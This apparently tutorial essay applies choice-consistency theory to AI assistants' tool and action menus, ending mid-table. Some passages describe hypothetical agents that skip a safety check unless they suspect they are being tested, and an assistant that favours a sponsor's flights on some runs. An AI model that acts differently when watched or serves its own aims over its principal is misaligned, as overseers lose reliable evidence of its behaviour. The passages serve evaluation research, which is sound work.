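1. Collect the plans the agent writes over many runs and merge those that differ only in wording.
2. Keep the tools the same throughout, so that every plan stays possible and keeps its value.
3. Give the agent chosen subsets of the plans, in varied orders, and tell it to pick one without adding or revising any.
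4. Test the picks for a stable ranking, using repeated runs if they vary.

This also gives the evaluator menus that removing tools cannot produce. For example, the booking assistant could choose between just the first two plans in the table. If its picks from fixed lists fit one ranking but its free choices do not, the problem probably lies in which plans it writes down. The developer should then have it write more plans before choosing, since retraining its preferences would not help. If its picks from fixed lists also conflict, its score for each plan may depend on the other plans listed. The developer can check this by having it score each plan in a separate prompt.

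## What the offered options tell an assistant about its principal

An option can change what an agent does even if the agent never picks it and no good plan needs it, because its presence on the menu may be evidence about the situation. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the standard example in 1957. A waiter in an unfamiliar restaurant offers a man salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00. The man would have steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he has doubts about this one, so he orders salmon. The waiter then returns and says the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs at $4.50. The man detests both, but he switches to steak because, in his experience, only good restaurants serve such dishes, and he now thinks a bad steak is less likely.

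In Sen's 1993 example, a new option reveals something about the person offering it. A distant acquaintance invites someone in for tea, and the guest accepts. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the guest would have gone home. These choices violate contraction consistency (alpha) because the guest picks going home from the menu of three but not from the menu of tea and going home, although the guest likes tea as much as before.

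Luce and Raiffa still thought that adding a clearly inferior option should not change the choice among the others. They limited this condition to cases where the new option gives no information about the situation, and held that in other cases one must restate the problem before applying the condition. Pattanaik and Xu (2019) proposed a general framework for choices that break the classical conditions, covering both menu-dependent information and menu-dependent criteria.

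### A reply to a complaint

Suppose an assistant has drafted a reply to a customer's complaint. It can send the reply or hold it until a person has read it. For some messages, the menu also includes telling the company's lawyers. After reading the complaint, the assistant estimates a 20% chance that it is serious rather than routine. The lawyers charge for their time, so telling them is always worse than holding the reply.

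| | Routine (80%) | Serious (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sending | 10 | −20 |
| Value of holding | 0 | 0 |
| Value of telling the lawyers | −5 | −2 |
| How often the lawyer option is on the menu | 10% | 90% |

The assistant first updates its beliefs on the menu A, using Bayes' rule:

P(s | A) = P(A | s) P(s) / Σ P(A | s′) P(s′),

where s is the situation and the sum runs over both situations. It then picks the option x in A with the highest expected utility, Σ P(s | A) u(x, s). The utility function u does not depend on the menu.

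1. If the menu has only send and hold, the complaint is serious with probability 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 2.7%. Sending is worth 9.2 on average, so the assistant sends.
2. If the lawyer option is there too, the probability is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 69%. Sending is now worth −10.8 and telling the lawyers −2.9, so the assistant holds.

The assistant holds the reply when it has three options but not when it has two, which violates alpha. This pattern also violates regularity, because adding the lawyer option raises the probability of holding from 0 to 1. Both choices still come from the same utility function.

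Sending is best as long as the probability of a serious complaint is below one third. That probability starts at 20%, so the assistant should switch to holding if the menu is more than twice as likely in serious cases as in routine ones, and here it is nine times as likely.

The violation benefits the company. Averaged over all complaints, this assistant earns 6.8 per message, while one that ignored the menu and always sent would earn 4. The best assistant that satisfies alpha sends when it has two options and tells the lawyers when it has three, which earns 6.04.

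This explanation can justify either sending or holding on any menu that contains both, because sending is best in one situation and holding in the other. But no belief justifies telling the lawyers when the assistant could hold, because holding is better in both situations. The assistant's beliefs must also be consistent across menus. The lawyer option appears on 26% of messages, so the weighted average of the assistant's probabilities, 69% with the option and 2.7% without it, is the original 20%. If the assistant reasons correctly from the evidence and the option's presence makes it more worried, the option's absence must make it less worried.

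### What shoppers infer from a product line

Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, uses the same reasoning to explain two patterns in shoppers' choices that look irrational: the compromise effect and a tendency to buy nothing when there are many options. He shows that both can arise when customers learn from the range of goods on sale.

In this model, some customers know how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product suits them. An assistant may be in the same position when it shops for its principal. Suppose the principal asks for online storage and says only that their needs are average. The provider sells plans of 100 and 500 gigabytes. The assistant can't tell which is closer to average, so it picks the 100-gigabyte plan because it is cheaper. If the provider also sells a plan of 2,000 gigabytes, the assistant can infer that many customers need a lot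 of storage and that 500 gigabytes is probably typical. It then picks the 500-gigabyte plan, and the two choices together violate alpha.

Kamenica's explanation of why shoppers buy nothing from a long range depends on sellers stocking the most popular varieties first. A short range then contains only items that suit many people, while a long one also includes items that suit few. A customer who cannot tell the items apart is more likely to get a suitable one from the short range, and may reasonably decline to pick from the long one.

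Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, measured where people thought the available products lay on a scale of price and quality, then used the answers to predict how far inference alone would change their choices. Inference accounted for two-thirds of the average size of the context effect and about half of its variation between product categories. Some menu effects in people therefore seem to have another cause. The proportion that inference explains could be quite different for language models, because the way they score options can produce reversals without any inference about the seller.

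### Inferring intent from a list of options

One tool researchers have developed for this kind of inference is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine has to infer it from what the person does. If the person wrote the machine's list of options, that list is also evidence of what they want.

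*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to the instructions themselves. An engineer, Alice, writes a reward function that tells a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considered lava, so her function gives no sensible value for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through. The paper's method instead treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants, given the terrain she had in mind. A function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on that terrain, so the robot cannot rule out that Alice wants it to avoid lava, and it goes around if it also plans cautiously.

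They compare this to ordinary conversation. If someone says some of the apples are red, we usually infer that not all are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". The inference works only if the speaker had the alternative in mind.

A missing option is also informative only if the principal chose to leave it out. Suppose the assistant had initially put the probability of a serious complaint at 40%. It should then hold, because sending would be worth −2 on average. If the principal had considered the lawyer option and left it out, the probability would fall to 7%, and the assistant could safely send. But if the developer wrote the tool list before the company had any lawyers, the option's absence is not evidence about the complaint, and an assistant that took it as reassurance would send when it should hold.

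#### Choosing a menu as a decision

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options that the person may never have listed. Switching off a robot, for example, is a choice between switching it off and letting it continue. They assume that a person picks option c from set C with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

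where r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that c leads to, the sum covers every option in C, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. This is Luce's rule again. The robot applies Bayes' rule to infer r.

A person who can either correct a robot's path or switch it off also chooses between two sets of options. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and model it with the same formula but a separate reliability, β₀. In one simulation, every available correction led the robot through lava, so the person switched it off. A robot that considered why the person had not corrected it became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that did not.

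We can apply the formula to a principal who picks the menu and leaves the final choice to the assistant. Suppose the principal knows whether the complaint is serious and expects the assistant to hold the reply if the lawyer option is listed and send it otherwise. For a serious complaint, listing the option is worth 0 and omitting it is worth −20. For a routine one, listing it is worth 0 and omitting it is worth 10. With β₀ at 0.11, the principal lists the option for 90% of serious complaints and 25% of routine ones. The option is therefore 3.6 times as likely to be listed when the complaint is serious, so the assistant is right to hold the reply when it sees the option.

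But if the principal expects the assistant to ignore the lawyer option, listing it makes no difference. Under the formula, the principal then lists it half the time in either case, so the assistant is right to ignore it. An option nobody should pick can work as a warning only if the principal expects the assistant to treat it as one.

Assuming that a principal chose deliberately is risky. Jeon and colleagues simulated people who varied in how carefully they chose between kinds of feedback (β₀), and robots that assumed the wrong β₀. The wrong assumption did little harm when people chose with at least moderate care. When people chose at random and the robot assumed they had a reason, its beliefs and later decisions were much worse. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should drop the assumption if the person seems to choose at random. The experiments used simulated people in small grid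 worlds, but the advice seems sensible for tool lists too, since many developers copy them from a template.

#### Menus the principal could not have written

A deliberate choice can also mislead an assistant that is wrong about which alternatives the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packets, high prices and fewer peanuts.

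Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in simulated grid worlds by varying the options a person had and the options the robot thought the person had. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot's beliefs usually changed too little to alter its plan. They also proved that some mistakes cancel out, so the expected loss is zero if the person would have picked the same option from either set and each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one.

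The worst results came when the two sets overlapped only partly and the best option was one the robot wrongly thought the person had. In the extreme case, the person's pick is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot infers the opposite of what they want. Even a small error can lead the robot to learn a badly wrong reward. This happened in one test where the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also rejected one path that ended elsewhere and avoided lava.

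For an assistant, the relevant alternatives are the other menus the principal could have provided. Suppose a platform has only two templates, one that lets the assistant send replies and one that lets it send replies with a copy to the sales team. A cautious principal picks the first. If the assistant thinks the principal could have added a "hold for review" option, it may wrongly infer that the principal dislikes reviews, when the principal would have chosen that option if the platform had allowed it.

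### Who wrote the menu

The lawyer option is useful evidence only if someone who knew about the complaint decided whether to list it. The table shows what the assistant should conclude from seeing all three options, for each way the lawyer option could have been added. The second and third columns give the share of menus that include the lawyer option.

| Source of the lawyer option | Routine | Serious | Probability of serious | Best choice |
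|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, case by case | 10% | 90% | 69% | hold |
| Developer, on every message | 100% | 100% | 20% | send |
| Principal as above, plus a third party on half of the remaining messages | 55% | 95% | 30% | send |

A retriever's shortlist is weaker evidence than it seems. The retriever may well include the lawyer option more often for serious complaints, because they contain words such as "contract" or "damages". But the assistant has read the same words, and its 20% estimate already reflects them. If it also treats the shortlist as a warning, it counts the same evidence twice. In this example, it would then hold replies that are worth 4 on average to send. The shortlist adds information only if the retriever uses something the assistant lacks, such as the customer's earlier complaints.

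Third parties may add options to influence the assistant. This is the steering described earlier, but here it works through a plausible inference from the options. Overcoming Bias' *Why We Like Middle Options, Small Menus* quotes Kamenica's result that a firm may sell an expensive, overly high-quality product at a loss because it greatly increases demand for the firm's other goods. Similarly, the storage provider could list a huge plan that hardly anyone needs, which would lead the assistant to buy the 500-gigabyte plan for a principal who needs 100.

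An assistant that knows about such tactics can allow for them. In the complaints example, it should stop treating the lawyer option as a reason to hold once a third party adds it to more than about 41% of the messages where the principal left it off. But the honest principal then loses a way to warn the assistant. It would be better for the software itself to label each option with its source, so that the assistant can draw conclusions only from the principal's options. A supplier who could write its own labels would claim to be the principal.

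#### Options that suggest a test

An evaluator may write a menu that no real principal would. Suppose an agent usually skips a slow safety check when its only options are to skip it or run it. The evaluator adds a third option, deleting the audit log, and the agent runs the check. This violates alpha, and at least two inferences from the menu could explain it. The agent may have concluded that somebody is tampering with the system, which would justify extra care, or that it is being tested and watched.

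The second explanation should concern the evaluator more. If the agent cared only about what happens to its principal, being observed would not be a reason to run the check. Its behaviour suggests that it also cares about how it appears, and it may skip the check again when the menu looks normal. Suspecting a test can also make an agent less careful, because it may think that a message sent in a test reaches nobody. Either way, its choices from strange menus are a poor guide to its choices from ordinary ones, so the evaluator should include menus taken from real use and compare the results.

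### Checking whether the menu was the reason

A developer who finds a reversal can test whether the system inferred something from the menu by telling it how the menu came about. In the complaints example, the developer could explain that the platform lists the lawyer option on every message. An assistant that had treated the option as evidence should then go back to sending. The developer can also provide the evidence without the option by saying that the principal asked for the lawyer option on this message but it is unavailable today.

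| Explanation | Menu | If the assistant infers from the menu | If the option itself shifts the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | send, hold | send | send |
| None | send, hold, lawyers | hold | hold |
| The platform always lists the lawyer option | send, hold, lawyers | send | hold |
| The principal wanted the lawyer option, but it is unavailable | send, hold | hold | send |

The last two rows distinguish between the possible explanations. Real results may be mixed, as they were for the shoppers. If the assistant reverses its choice on 30 of 100 complaints when it is given no explanation and on 10 when it is given one, inference probably accounts for about two-thirds of the 30 reversals.

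Adding a sentence to the prompt can change a model's choices for unrelated reasons, so the developer should also try an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Telling the assistant that the software chose its options at random would remove the evidence they give about its principal, but it could also make the assistant suspect a test. The assistant may also not believe the explanation, so if the reversal persists, it could still be due to what the assistant infers from the options.

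Another version of the check, which psychologists have used with people, separates beliefs from choices. The developer shows the assistant each menu and asks how likely the complaint is to be serious. In a fresh conversation, the developer states one of these estimates as a fact and offers only the options to send or hold. If the assistant sends when the figure is 3% and holds when it is 69%, its stated beliefs are enough to explain the reversal. This version relies on the assistant reporting the beliefs it acts on, which it may not do.

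PrefGraph's hiring example would be a good case to try. In it, GPT-4o-mini switched from a phone screen to hold when automatic rejection was added to the options. The model may have inferred that an employer who rejects people automatically sets a high bar. However, PrefGraph built the menus from a fixed list of actions, so the extra action was not evidence about the employer. If telling the model this removed the reversal, the developer would need to explain where the menus come from. If the reversal remained, the cause would more likely be how the model compares options.

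Even when the check indicates that the assistant inferred something from the menu, the inference may be wrong. The assistant in the complaints example is right to hold its reply because the lawyer option appears far more often with serious complaints. A developer can look up that frequency in past cases. If the option is less than twice as common in serious cases as in routine ones, the assistant is holding replies it should send, and the developer should correct its beliefs about the menu, not its utilities.

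## Rules that refer to the menu, and when two options are the same

An assistant that follows a rule about the other options on a menu can respond to those options without learning anything from them. Sen's example is a guest who likes cake but learned as a child never to take the largest slice. The guest takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when the host adds a large one. These choices violate contraction consistency (alpha), because the guest picks the medium slice from all three but not from the original two.

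Choosing this way would be a mistake for a guest who only wanted as much cake as possible, but not for a polite guest, although both make the same choices. Sen therefore denied that anyone can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing the aims or norms behind them. A guest who took the medium slice both times would satisfy alpha but be rude at the smaller table. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), Sen answers yes but accepts that there are still practical reasons to use the conditions. One such reason for a developer is that a violation shows where to look for a rule or a fault.

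### The harshest sanction available

Suppose a moderation assistant can warn an author, hide a post or suspend an account. It acts as firmly as its instructions allow, and it can always refuse to act. The table compares an instruction never to use the most severe sanction available with an instruction never to suspend an account.

| Sanctions on the menu | Never the most severe available | Never suspend |
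|---|---|---|
| warn, hide, suspend | hide | hide |
| warn, hide | warn | hide |
| warn, suspend | warn | warn |
| hide, suspend | hide | hide |
| suspend | refuse | refuse |
| Alpha | fails | passes |

The instruction about the most severe sanction also violates gamma, because the assistant chooses a warning from both two-sanction menus that include one, but not when all three sanctions are available. A top-two shortlist can produce the same pattern, so one cannot infer the rule from the choices alone.

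This violation is probably a fault. If the suspension tool goes offline for an hour, the assistant stops hiding harmful posts and only warns their authors, although the posts are no less harmful. Anyone who adds a permanent ban to the menu can also get the assistant to suspend accounts. The developer probably wanted to reserve the last resort for a human moderator, and could do that by forbidding the assistant to use the most severe sanction listed in the company's written policy, whether or not that sanction is available.

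Other rules of this kind make sense as they stand. In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a diner leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. An agent that runs jobs on a company's shared computers might wait when only one machine is free but take a machine when two are. This pattern violates alpha, but the rule is about what remains for other people, which depends on the menu.

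### Refusals

A rule against a fixed list of actions satisfies alpha if refusal is an option on every menu. The assistant ranks the permitted actions first, in order of preference, then refusal, then the forbidden actions. Since refusal is always available, the assistant never chooses a forbidden action.

An assistant can seem inconsistent if the developer's model of its choices leaves out refusal. Suppose the assistant is not allowed to delete posts, suspend accounts or report users to the police. If it refuses and its reply names no action, the logging software records the first action listed.

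| Menu, in listed order | What the assistant does | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| delete, suspend | refuses | delete |
| suspend, delete, report | refuses | suspend |

The assistant refused both times, but the log shows a violation of alpha because it records suspension as the choice from three actions but not from two. Refusals also caused some of GPT-4o-mini's failures in PrefGraph's moderation task. Dropping refused calls from the log would remove the false violation, but it would also hide any inconsistent refusals.

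Some choice rules refer to the menu itself. Sen describes a reader who chooses the government's newspaper when several are on sale but buys nothing once the government has banned the others. Bossert and Suzumura report that Gaertner and Xu modelled this kind of protest in 2004 by letting a chooser select nothing at all. Listing refusal as an option does not restore alpha, because the reader still picks the paper from the longer menu and refuses it on the shorter one.

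A moderation assistant would behave like this reader if it suspended accounts when it could also warn the user or hide the post, but refused to suspend them when an operator had removed every other sanction. It might refuse because the milder options are gone, or because it takes the short menu as evidence that something is wrong. A developer should investigate in either case, but can only find such cases if the log records refusals.

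### Testing choices against a stated rule

A developer who knows the rule can test whether the assistant's choices are otherwise consistent. Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a set N of pairs (A, x), each meaning that the chooser may not pick x from menu A. The admissible options on A are those the norm leaves open, and every menu must have at least one. Choices are then rationalizable given the norm if there is a fixed relation R such that

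x is in C(A) if and only if x is admissible on A and x R y for every admissible y on A.

When N is empty, this is the ordinary theory. Bossert and Suzumura also adapt Richter's congruence condition and prove that their version holds exactly when a single stable ranking explains the choices among admissible options.

When the moderation assistant picks a single option and there are no ties, the developer can use the earlier arrow test but draw arrows only to admissible options. When the assistant can warn, hide or suspend and it hides the post, the developer draws an arrow from hiding to warning but not to suspension, because the rule excludes suspension. When it can only warn or hide, the rule excludes hiding, so the developer draws no arrow. The arrows form no cycle, so the assistant passes.

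It could still fail in two ways. It might break the rule, for example by hiding the post when hiding is the most severe sanction available. Or it might follow the rule but choose inconsistently, by hiding the post when suspension is also available but issuing only a warning when deletion is also available. The rule allows both hiding and warning on both menus, so these choices contradict each other.

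The test has less power than the ordinary one. Under this rule, only one sanction is admissible on a menu of two, so the assistant's choice doesn't reveal how it ranks them. No menu can reveal where suspension ranks, because no sanction is more severe.

The developer must also write the rule down before reading the log. Otherwise, N could forbid every option the assistant did not pick. Each menu would then have only one admissible option, so there would be no arrows and any record would pass. Bossert and Suzumura don't limit where a norm can come from, though they say they don't regard every such norm as desirable.

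Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, studied a chooser who picks the second-largest option when a single option is largest, and all the largest options when several tie. They found conditions on choices alone that characterise this behaviour, so a tester can check for it without listing forbidden pairs.

Bossert and Suzumura object that the rule fits few situations. If a basket holds one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples is not being polite by taking the orange, because everyone else may prefer oranges. Similarly, in moderation, hiding one post on the day of a sale may hurt a shop more than a brief suspension in a quiet week, so the order of severity has to come from the company's policy. A tester who inferred the order from the assistant's choices would be assuming what the test is meant to check.

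### Describing the options in full

Critics of Sen reply that these violations come from incomplete descriptions. The polite guest does not treat "the medium slice" as one option. The guest likes the medium slice when a larger one remains and dislikes it when it is the largest. Similarly, the moderation assistant has two ways of hiding a post, and one ranking covers both:

1. hide the post when something more severe is available
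2. warn the author
3. hide the post when nothing more severe is available

Because the two menus now contain different versions of hiding, alpha no longer applies to the pair of choices.

Redescribing the options can also remove cycles. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a guest who takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, to be polite, a small apple over a big one. The cycle disappears if taking the big apple and leaving a friend the small one counts as a different outcome from taking the big apple over an orange.

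This approach explains the same choices as a norm does, but it makes different predictions in other cases. A norm excludes an option whatever the alternatives, while this approach allows a low-ranked option to be chosen over a worse one. If the assistant would hide a dangerous post rather than leave it up, even when hiding is the most severe sanction available, it is weighing severity against harm rather than following a strict rule against choosing the most severe sanction.

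It is hard to decide how much of the menu to include in an option's description. If the tester describes every option by its whole menu, "search" becomes "search, chosen from search, query and code runner". No option then appears on two menus, so alpha can never fail. Twenty tools become 10,485,760 separate options, and the tester can't use the assistant's choices from one menu to predict its choices from any other.

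Filipović (2024) illustrates the problem in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* with Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" counts as its own option, Herb's preferences are transitive, but redescribing options this way would make anyone's preferences transitive.

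### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome, who raised this problem in 1991, proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He called such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but require indifference between outcomes when no justifier separates them. Either way, Herb's preferences are irrational, because the shares he turned down do not affect the return on the ones he bought.

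Broome's own example is harder. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because he thinks choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. Filipović takes Broome's principle to allow two kinds of staying at home if one really is cowardly. Mamou takes it to imply that the two are the same outcome.

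Filipović also asks what the principle implies if Maurice's reason is that he would feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them. To answer, Broome would seem to need a list of feelings that can justify a preference, and he could not derive that list from consistency alone.

Two other proposals avoid judging the chooser's reasons. James Dreier suggested asking about choices that could never occur. The moderation assistant's ranking implies that it prefers hiding a post when suspension is available to hiding it when nothing more severe is available. No menu can offer both, but an evaluator could ask the assistant which it prefers. Mamou objects that someone with a reasonable explanation for a cycle may still fail such a test, and Filipović objects that Herb could easily pass it. Mamou's own view is that a description should include everything the chooser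 cares about, and that decision theory does not restrict what that can be. As Filipović points out, Herb cares about the alternatives, so Mamou's view excuses him too.

Filipović concludes that we should stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some domains and not in others. A developer could treat alpha the same way, applying it to an agent's choice of search tools but not to its use of shared machines, where the agent is expected to be polite. But an agent that took machines erratically would then go unnoticed, unless the developer tested those choices against the stated norm.

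Broome's principle is easier to defend for a deployed assistant than for Maurice. Filipović asks why Maurice should ignore a difference that matters to him, but an assistant acts for a principal, so a difference counts only if it matters to the principal. Some cases remain difficult. For example, if a platform publishes its available sanctions, an author may resent receiving the most severe one, and the company may reasonably care about that resentment.

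### Names, prices and list positions

A deployer can apply Broome's principle to the details that most often change in a tool list.

| What changes | Same option? | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Name | yes | the principal asked for a tool by name |
| Position in the list | yes | the order carries information, such as a ranking by reliability |
| Price | no | the principal does not care about so small a difference |
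| Data or permissions behind an unchanged name | no | the change cannot affect the task |

Treating a renamed tool as a new option can hide a violation of alpha. Suppose the support assistant picks the database query when "search" and the code runner are also available. A developer then removes the code runner and renames the search tool "web_lookup", and the assistant picks "web_lookup" over the query. A test that identifies tools by name counts "search" and "web_lookup" as different options, so it finds no violation. To detect the violation, the tester has to record both names as the same tool.

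Duplicate names can also defeat a rule that refers to the menu. If the moderation platform lists suspension twice, as "suspend" and "suspend_user", neither is uniquely the most severe, so Baigent and Gaertner's rule would let the assistant use either. Unlike two apples in a basket, however, the two entries are the same sanction.

If each price makes a tool a separate option and prices change with every call, no option ever recurs and alpha cannot fail. The tester can keep these options separate but add an arrow from every cheaper version of a tool to the more expensive ones. Suppose an assistant picks search at 2 cents over the query at 3 cents, and later picks the query at 3 cents over search at 1 cent. These picks are consistent until the tester adds the arrow from search at 1 cent to search at 2 cents, which completes a cycle from search at 2 cents to the query, to search at 1 cent and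 back. The cycle shows that the cut in the price of search cannot justify the switch to the query.

Before collecting any choices, the deployer should therefore write down:

- which differences make two tools or actions distinct options, with a stable identifier for each option that survives renaming
- every rule that refers to the menu, with the order of severity or size it relies on
- how the log records a refusal

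If the deployer cannot decide whether a difference between two options matters, the tester can run the analysis twice, once counting the difference and once ignoring it. If a violation appears only when the difference is ignored, it depends on whether the difference matters, and the principal should decide that. If the violation appears both times, the way the options were described did not cause it.

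## Two objectives in one agent

A travel assistant might serve its user on most runs and favour a sponsor's flights on the rest. Its choices could then conflict even if it followed consistent preferences within each kind of run. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) works out how much an observer can learn about both sets of preferences from the choices alone.

### The Luce Alignment Model

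Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model gives every option two positive numbers: its utility u to the principal and its utility v to the system itself. On each run, the system follows the principal with probability w and its own utility otherwise. Either way, it picks by Luce's rule, so its overall probability of picking x from menu A is

p(x, A) = w u(x) / Σ u(y) + (1 − w) v(x) / Σ v(y),

where both sums run over the options in A.

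Suleymanov calls w the system's compliance and the similarity of u and v its alignment. A compliant but badly aligned system makes almost the same choices as a well-aligned one. It is riskier, though, because a small drop in w could do the principal a lot of harm.

Suppose an assistant can book a cheap flight (x), a mid-priced flight (y) or a sponsored flight (z). The principal's utilities for x, y and z are 6, 3 and 1, the system's are 1, 3 and 6, and w is 0.55.

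| Menu | x | y | z | Most frequent pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | 47.9% | 52.1% | | y |
| {x, z} | 53.6% | | 46.4% | x |
| {y, z} | | 56.2% | 43.8% | y |
| {x, y, z} | 37.5% | 30.0% | 32.5% | x |

The assistant picks x most often from the full menu but y most often from {x, y}, so its most frequent picks violate alpha. Regularity still holds because any mixture of two Luce rules is a random utility model.

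The reversal happens because adding the sponsored flight to the menu draws away 60% of the runs that follow the system's own utility but only 10% of those that follow the principal. Among the remaining runs, the share that follow the principal rises from 55% to 73%, and the principal prefers x to y.

### When the ratio condition fails

Suleymanov proves that a system of this kind satisfies Luce's ratio condition on every menu if and only if w is 0, w is 1, or v is a constant multiple of u. The condition holds in those three cases because the system follows a single Luce rule.

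In every other case, some pair of options has different values of u/v. Adding a third option changes the odds between that pair unless both rules choose the third option equally often. In the example, both rules choose y 30% of the time from the full menu, so adding y leaves the odds of x against z at 15 to 13. A tester who only added and removed y would find nothing wrong.

But an option can take equal shares only if its u/v lies strictly between those of the other two, and only one of the three options can be in the middle. Adding or removing one of the others must therefore change the odds. Here, adding z raises the odds of x against y from 0.92 to 1.25.

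### Recovering the weight and the utilities

A tester who can also observe the principal's choices can calculate w. Let h be the principal's choice probabilities, A the full menu and B the pair {x, y}.

1. The principal picks the three flights 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, which gives utilities in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1.
2. The change in the system's odds is D = p(x, A) p(y, B) − p(y, A) p(x, B), which is zero when the ratio condition holds. Here it is 0.0516.
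3. The matching comparison between the system and the principal is F = p(x, A) h(y, B) − p(y, A) h(x, B) + h(x, A) p(y, B) − h(y, A) p(x, B), or 0.0938.
4. The weight is D/F = 0.55.
5. The system's own choice probabilities are (p − wh)/(1 − w). On the full menu these are 10%, 30% and 60%, which gives utilities in the ratio 1 : 3 : 6.

Dividing D by F gives w because D equals w(1 − w)K and F equals (1 − w)K, where K depends only on the two utilities and the menus.

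The estimate needs a lot of data. Even if the tester knew the principal's probabilities exactly, 200 runs on each of these two menus would give w a standard error of about 0.16. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 2,100 runs per menu.

If the system's choices match the principal's exactly, the tester can't tell whether the system is deferring or has the same preferences. If the choices differ but the ratio condition holds, w must be 0.

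Suleymanov suggests that a tester could generate the principal's choices artificially, so the principal does not have to be a real person. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar setup. It gives language models written instructions for 23 different preference profiles, including selfish, altruistic and inequality-averse ones, so the researchers know which preferences each agent is supposed to have.

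#### When only the system's choices are visible

Most deployment logs contain only the system's choices. Suleymanov shows that with four or more options, these choices generically determine both utilities, meaning that utilities drawn at random have zero probability of being an exception.

The tester sets u(x) = v(x) = 1 and guesses a value k for u(y). If the guess is right, the principal's runs cancel out of

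g(A) = k p(x, A) − p(y, A),

and 1/g(A) is proportional to the sum of v over the menu A. The menus {x, y, z, t} and {x, y} together contain the same options, counted with repeats, as {x, y, z} and {x, y, t}. It follows that

1/g({x, y, z, t}) + 1/g({x, y}) = 1/g({x, y, z}) + 1/g({x, y, t}).

This equation is cubic in k. By symmetry, v(y) also solves it, so two of its three solutions are usually the true utilities and the third is spurious.

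In Suleymanov's example, the principal's utilities are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the system's are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and w is 0.75. For the second option, the solutions are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Each pair of solutions implies a weight, and the tester keeps the pair whose weight also appears in the calculations for the other options. The only weights that do are 0.75 and its complement, 0.25.

The tester cannot rule out the mirror image, because swapping u with v and w with 1 − w leaves every probability unchanged. The tester learns how far apart the two objectives are and that one of them governs three-quarters of the runs, but not whether that one is the principal's.

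With only three options, the model has five unknowns and the menus supply only five independent probabilities, so a good fit would prove little. With four options, there are seven unknowns and 17 independent probabilities, which makes the model testable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, had proved that menus of three are enough when there are at least four options, and that pairs alone are enough with at least five. All these results assume two objectives and exact probabilities, not samples. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) left mixtures of three or more as an open problem. An assistant that answers to a user, a sponsor and a developer could be such a mixture.

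### Other explanations for the same choices

Similar options, shortlists and joint scoring can also break the ratio condition, so a failure alone doesn't show that a system has aims of its own. The model's other predictions can rule out some of these causes. The model implies regularity, so it can't explain an attraction effect. A tester who knows the principal's choices can also check whether D/F has the same value, between 0 and 1, wherever the odds change, as the model requires. A tester who got 0.55 from one pair of menus and 0.20 from another should reject the model if there is too much data for chance to explain the gap.

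Even when the model fits well, v may not represent anything the system wants. The model exactly fits an assistant that follows its principal on 90% of runs and picks at random on the rest, with w at 0.9 and v equal for all options. The commuter in the bus example is not disobeying anyone, but the model fits the commuter's choices almost exactly, with one rule that nearly always picks the car and another that nearly always picks a bus.

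An ambiguous request can have the same effect. If a user asks for a good hotel, an assistant might take "good" to mean quiet in 55% of runs and close to the conference in 45%. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) argues that AI agents may go against people's preferences because people cannot fully express them. In its experiment on risky choices, one agent received a person's 13 earlier choices and another received the person's written instructions. The agent with the choices did better overall, but the gap almost closed for people whose instructions resembled ones written by an AI. A tester who finds a second objective should therefore clarify the request and repeat the runs. If the second objective disappears, the agent was probably interpreting the original request in two ways.

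A log that pools different users can also look like a mixture, even if the system serves each user faithfully. The tester should fit the model separately for each user, or at least for each group of users who gave the same instructions.

### Second objectives that cause no violation

A system can also serve two objectives and satisfy the ratio condition. Suppose the travel assistant weighs both objectives on every run instead of alternating between them. It gives each flight the weight u(x)^0.55 × v(x)^0.45 and picks by Luce's rule. The weights are about 2.7 for x, 3 for y and 2.2 for z on every menu, so the odds between any two flights never change.

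| Assistant | x from {x, y} | x from {x, y, z} | y from {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|
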